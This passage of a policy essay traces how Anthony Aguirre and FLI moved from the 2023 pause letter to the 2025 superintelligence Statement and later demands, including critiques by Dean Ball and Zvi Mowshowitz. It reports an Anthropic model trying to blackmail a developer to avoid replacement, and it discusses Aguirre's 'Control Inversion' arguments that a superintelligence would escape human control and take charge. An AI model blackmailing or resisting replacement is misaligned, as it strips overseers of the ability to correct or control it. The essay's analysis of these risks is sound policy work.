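The Statement is the hardest to apply. Grok 4 took about this much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and was plainly not superintelligent, so with hindsight the ban would not have covered it. But a regulator would have to decide before training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the Statement to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. On his reading, someone has to estimate that chance for each large run. The Statement could also be read more strictly. FLI wrote that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence, and every large run at such a company is arguably a step in developing it. That reading would make the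 Statement about as restrictive as the 2023 letter. Mowshowitz's reading fits the text better, since FLI praised AI tools in the same document and did not ask anyone to pause.

A ban on a capability has one advantage over a fixed cap, which is that it can account for better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP will produce stronger systems, and the Statement might eventually forbid such a run while the 2025 cap still allowed it. The drawback is that an inspector cannot measure a system's capabilities before it is trained, as they can with the number of operations.

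### Dean Ball and other critics

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, attacked the Statement on X and later debated Tegmark in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. His main objection was that a ban would require a statute defining superintelligence. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law and wrote code better than anyone, and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but he argued that a ban would outlaw it under many plausible definitions of superintelligence.

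Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He said that campaigners against child pornography built a consensus for a ban before experts worked out the legal definitions, and that FLI hoped to do the same. He also argued that lawmakers need not define superintelligence, because they could require companies to convince independent experts that a system's harms are acceptably small, as drug makers must.

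Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime, not a ban. Stuart Russell had already said in the press release that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark, in the same release, said experts "want to ban it". As long as nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, a licence and a ban have the same effect. Their effects would differ if a company applied for a licence with weak evidence and a regulator was under pressure to accept it.

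Ball also argued that politics might lead a licensing regulator with broad powers to block useful systems because they threaten jobs, but he said a vote on whether a model was likely to take over the world would not concern him much. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government, which put the two closer together than they were on the Statement.

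Ball's objection to the first condition is harder to answer. He argued that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do this, which would create a monopoly, perhaps "a global governmental cartel". He said he would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed that FLI included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

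Mowshowitz, who also signed, denied that the only choices were a world authority and building superintelligence as soon as possible. The treaty in Aguirre's essay is a more concrete alternative. It still needs an international agency, but that agency would not build superintelligence. None of this explains how scientists would reach a consensus on a system that nobody may build. Tegmark's best example was nuclear power, where a company must calculate the risk of a meltdown before construction starts. Engineers can do that because they understand reactors, but no comparable theory exists for superintelligence. If Ball is right about the research, the ban would be permanent in practice.

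He also feared that regulation would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities". Tegmark and Aguirre answered that controllable tools can deliver most of what people want from AI, and Tegmark thought it better to get superintelligence safely in 20 years than to rush to build it in three. Less would be lost under the Statement than under Aguirre's essay, because companies could still build AGI. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues instead that only a good superintelligence can protect people from a bad one. This assumes that someone knows how to build a good one, which the signers dispute.

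The same article predicts that a Western ban would move the research to China, rogue states and criminals. Criminals are an unlikely threat while training takes enormous clusters of scarce chips, but China is a serious one. Tegmark distinguished two races. In the first, countries compete for economic and military dominance, which he said they can win with tools they control. He called the second, a race to release an uncontrollable superintelligence, a "suicide race" that the Chinese Communist Party does not want to enter. As evidence he repeated Elon Musk's story of warning Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China in their place. The argument about incentives is sound but limited, and a second-hand anecdote is weak evidence for it. A government that believed it had solved the control problem would no longer be deterred, and the Statement includes no way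 to check what any country is doing.

### What Aguirre and FLI have asked for since

In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI safety rules with a budget of up to $8 million, which began in five US states. On 4 March a coalition of religious, conservative, labour and progressive groups issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which its members had drafted at workshops and ratified in New Orleans. FLI's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Aguirre, by then president and CEO, calling the declaration a "North Star" for the movement. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have endorsed it, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

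The ban on superintelligence is one of the Declaration's 33 principles. Its wording is almost the same as the Statement's, but it requires scientific consensus only that development "can" be done safely, a lower bar than "will". Another principle goes further than the Statement by ruling out the design of AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, however capable they are, with no conditions for lifting the ban. Most of the other principles cover matters such as protecting children from manipulative chatbots, labelling AI-generated content and making developers liable for harm.

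Aguirre's most specific demands since the Statement came during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wrote that every country must immediately introduce:

- licensing that forces companies to guarantee that systems are safe and controllable, before development and again before release
- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
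- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement"
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, which can then build even better AI. Aguirre neither repeated the call to prohibit superintelligence nor gave a compute limit. Licensing and liability come from his essay. A country without any leading labs can enforce market exclusion, and can do so without a treaty, which was useful in a week when President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

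In November FLI published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which is again about the process of building AI and not the finished system. FLI still supports the ban, and the Statement is still open for signature, but a halt to recursive self-improvement has largely replaced the ban as its central demand. The halt is more practical because regulators could apply it to work that companies are doing now, without first deciding whether the result would be superintelligent.

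## Why Aguirre says the demands changed, and how others read the change

Aguirre does not seem to have explained directly why a six-month pause gave way to a ban with no end date. By his account, FLI never stopped asking for a pause. "We still call for a pause," he told Filan in an interview published in February 2025, a month before he rewrote his essay and eight months before the Statement on Superintelligence. The FLI position he described had three main parts: mandatory licensing for the most powerful AI systems, a halt to companies' AGI development until there was "a much better system in place for managing the risks", and no development of superintelligence without very strong guarantees, such as a proof of safety, which nobody can give at present.

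By early 2025, FLI had replaced the six-month limit with a condition and already opposed superintelligence. In October it published one of its three demands separately, this time requiring scientific consensus instead of proof and adding public support as a condition.

Aguirre has said little about what the 2023 letter achieved. He told Filan that it marked a change for FLI, which had mostly funded research and informed policymakers but had since "pushed a little bit more for the things that we feel are needed". He did not claim that the letter slowed anyone down, and in 2024 he had written that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also did not call the fixed term a mistake. The most likely reason he dropped it, though this is an inference, is that the joint halt never began. FLI had wanted labs to use those six months to write safety protocols. The dates fit this explanation, since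 he published his case for a limit with no expiry date about two months after the six months ran out.

Other campaigners had also dropped the six-month figure. About nine months after the letter, Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his group also wanted to halt large training runs, but "not necessarily" for six months.

### A race that nobody can leave alone

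Competition is one of Aguirre's main reasons for wanting governments to impose limits. In the 2025 version of the essay that Aguirre (2023) first called *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, he wrote that a race to AGI can end in only four ways:

- an agreement or an outside force stops it
- one side builds strong AGI and then stops the others
- the sides destroy each other's capacity to continue
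- several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time

He thought the second would probably turn into the third, because a government that saw a rival about to win would try to steal or destroy the rival's system first. In the fourth, the racers have no time for careful work on control, so either the AI ends up in charge or hostile powers each hold an extremely dangerous weapon. The remaining option is to stop, which no participant can do alone while the others carry on. Governments would therefore have to stop the companies and then agree with one another to stop themselves.

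The argument depends on governments seeing a rival's lead in AI as a threat to their existence. If they expected the lead to give the rival only an economic advantage, they would have much less reason to attack. Aguirre says the AI need not be powerful enough to pose such a threat, as long as governments believe it is.

The record from 2023 supports what Aguirre says about the companies, since no leading lab stopped when FLI asked. In his essay he began with the US government instead. FLI's letter had already warned of a race, and by the autumn he had also learned that asking the companies to stop was not enough. In a July 2025 interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI*, he said that "market forces alone" would not turn companies away from unsafe development. In 2026 he called a White House executive order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough",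 according to Feedbagel, a site that collects FLI's statements.

### Shorter timelines and a runaway process

When Aguirre and his colleagues started FLI, human-level AI seemed decades away. In February 2024 he wrote that AI systems able to compete with experts might be only a few years off. He cited a forecast on Metaculus, his own forecasting site, which gave a 50 per cent chance that a "strong" form of general AI would arrive between 2026 and 2038.

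But shorter timelines explain why FLI began asking for limits better than why it later asked for stricter ones, because FLI already thought in March 2023 that human-level AI might come sooner than many expected. Aguirre's own predictions also changed less than one might expect. In both versions of the essay, he estimated the chances that AI would reach human level at various abilities by scaling up existing methods, by combining them with other known techniques, or by using new ones. Both times, he put the chance that new techniques would be needed at 5 per cent for planning and 30 per cent for an accurate model of the world. Reasoning was the big exception. In 2024 he gave scaling alone a 40 per cent chance of being enough, but by March 2025, after the first reasoning models, he gave it 95 per cent and regarded the problem as "essentially solved". That should have made him more worried,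 yet in the same revision he raised both of his compute caps.

He also paid more attention in 2025 to AI systems that help build better AI systems. He described a series of feedback loops, each faster than the last. People working with AI assistance take a year or two to develop a new model. AI systems can produce training data for their successors over months, and build their own software tools in days or weeks. Groups of AI systems might find better ways to work together within hours. He gave no timescale for the last stage, in which systems improve themselves without human help.

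This is a good reason to act early. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe, because a company that has spent a fortune on it will be under pressure to use it, and someone may steal or leak it. But this is a poor argument for drawing the line at superintelligence, as FLI did in the Statement. Aguirre wrote that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level", because AGI would be able to design its own successors. If he is right, a government that bans only superintelligence would have to intervene just when development is fastest. The argument better supports his view that nobody should build AGI, or his September 2026 demand for a halt to recursive self-improvement. He had already written, in a footnote to the 2025 essay, that it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously.

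In July 2025, Aguirre told Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, that his biggest fear was AI intensifying the present system of incentives, in which companies optimize for simple things such as attention and revenue. He feared this more than a runaway. He returns to the concern throughout *A Better Path for AI*, his later series of essays. According to *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, the series covers races for attention, attachment and automation as well as the race for superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would do little about the first three, for which his remedies include liability, limits on access and external guardrails.

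### *Control Inversion*

In 2025 Aguirre also published *Control Inversion*, a paper arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence. He says people have meaningful control of a system if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they would lose this control. If the system's goals conflict with theirs, they face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even if its goals match theirs perfectly, it thinks too fast and in too complex a way for them to direct it. In practice, competition also pushes developers to hand over decisions and neglect safeguards.

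He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the staff. During the executive's eight-hour day, the staff get through ten working weeks. They must either wait for instructions or make nearly every decision themselves. Aguirre gave Clearer Thinking a similar example of a worker who operates a thousand times faster than the person in charge and has been told to invent a fusion reactor. The worker would have to wait hours or days for an answer to each design question, such as how big the reactor should be, and so would probably just decide.

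Speed is partly the developer's choice, though. A developer could run a superintelligence slowly or make it stop for approval, and Aguirre's own cap on inference would limit its speed. Slowing the system would make it less useful, which a developer in a race would be reluctant to accept. At least for speed, the second reason therefore depends on the third. An agreement that ended the race would weaken both, but the gap in complexity would remain. Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers used formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually.

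Greenberg suggested that more capable systems might be easier to control because they would better understand what people want. Aguirre replied that a system can know what people want without caring, and cited an Anthropic model that tried to blackmail a developer after learning of a plan to replace it. But he saw some evidence that models become more coherent in their ethics as they improve. That might make a system safer without making it easier to control, just as parents can keep their children safe without taking orders from them.

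From this he concludes that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. Whoever built one first would not control it for long, so racing to build one defeats its own purpose. He says the paper does not advocate any policy, so it is not his explanation for the ban. But FLI needed an argument like this much more for an open-ended ban than for a six-month pause, because it could no longer say that the halt was too short for a rival to catch up. Aguirre told Greenberg that his "job one" was to persuade decision-makers that nobody will develop a superintelligence that people can control.

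Aguirre compared the US- and China-led agreement he wanted to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which worked because the US and the Soviet Union both supported it. The comparison is imperfect because those two countries kept their own nuclear weapons while asking others to do without them, whereas Aguirre wants the US and China to forgo superintelligence themselves.

Aguirre's confidence that control is impossible has varied. In February 2024 he wrote that superhuman general AI was "likely to be uncontrollable in several senses". He told Filan that "we don't know" whether controlling superintelligence is an unsolvable problem. In his March 2025 essay he wrote that the impossibility of controlling it "approaches a mathematical fact". That view suits a ban much better than a pause, but he has not given it as the reason for the change.

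### A crisp target and missing political will

Aguirre came closest to explaining a change directly in March 2025, when he separated superintelligence from AGI. He wrote that some kinds of AI development must be prohibited and others must be managed. He put runaway progress to superintelligence among the kinds to prohibit, where he said definitions should be "as crisp as possible". He put powerful general AI, which he said already exists and has many grey areas, among the kinds to manage.

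That accounts for the structure of his essay, but it makes the Statement harder to explain. In July 2025 he told Greenberg that a compute cap was a blunt instrument but "crisp and straightforward". He said people could measure compute, audit it and make international agreements about it without fighting over "how exactly to interpret different words". Three months later FLI published the Statement, which sets no numerical limit and depends on how people interpret its words. His own definition of superintelligence is also imprecise. He wrote that it would far surpass people in all domains, and that this might be a matter of generality, quality, speed or something else.

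The Statement makes more sense as an attempt to build support, since thirty words are easier to agree on than five tiers of licensing. In 2024 Aguirre wrote that the political will for limits could come from a widespread understanding that the human era might be ending. In 2025 he added that this understanding would probably require either an intense effort by advocacy groups or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster", and that he hoped for the former. FLI's introduction to the Statement, which Mowshowitz quoted in full, gives the Statement's aim as "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

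Aguirre published the detailed plan seven months before FLI collected the signatures, which is a little odd if broad agreement was supposed to come first. He may have written the plan for policymakers and then found that it needed much more public support. But this is also an inference, and FLI did not ask the signers to endorse his essay.

### How observers compare the demands

FLI's demands grew longer, from a pause of at least six months to an indefinite ban, but Mowshowitz thinks it asked for less in 2025. He describes the 2023 letter as a call for prior restraint on all further frontier models. He places the Statement between that letter and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, which did not call for any particular law. He writes that companies can go on building ordinary AI under the Statement. Its loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within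 the next few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. The documents support him on scope, since the Statement leaves companies free to build even AGI.

Mowshowitz also regrets his first reaction to the letter. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was happy that it existed, and he now writes, "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He argues that the letter weakened the extinction warning that followed in May 2023, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, by claiming that all such people want a pause. The warning's list of signers shows little sign of damage, since it included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His claim about mockery is more plausible. However, opponents who say that FLI itself wants a pause are right, since Aguirre told Filan so in 2025, although this is not apparent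 from the Statement alone.

The Center for AI Safety compared the same three documents in its newsletter. It described the 2023 letter as a call for "a specific policy on a clear time frame", its own warning as an attempt to establish a consensus, and the Statement as a combination of a broad consensus and a call for action. The description of the letter makes it sound more precise than it was, since FLI set no maximum length for the pause. But the newsletter is right that the Statement is the better way to show agreement, because a retired admiral or a member of the clergy can oppose superintelligence without having a view on which models are more powerful than GPT-4.

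Ball and other critics of the Statement complained that FLI had not worked out how to implement a ban, much as Grimmelmann had called the 2023 letter vague. According to the newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander and others defended statements of consensus as a way to motivate people to develop the details. FLI's history gives this defense some support. FLI named no threshold or regulator in March 2023, but six months later it was recommending registration and licensing, and Aguirre's essay later supplied numerical caps. Even with these details, no government has adopted the caps.

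Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety both attribute the letter and the Statement to FLI, and neither mentions Aguirre when comparing them. The attribution is fair, but the comparisons leave out his essay, where the change from a pause to a lasting limit is clearest. Even in the essay's 2025 version, Aguirre labels the first step towards that limit "Pause", though he gives it no fixed length.
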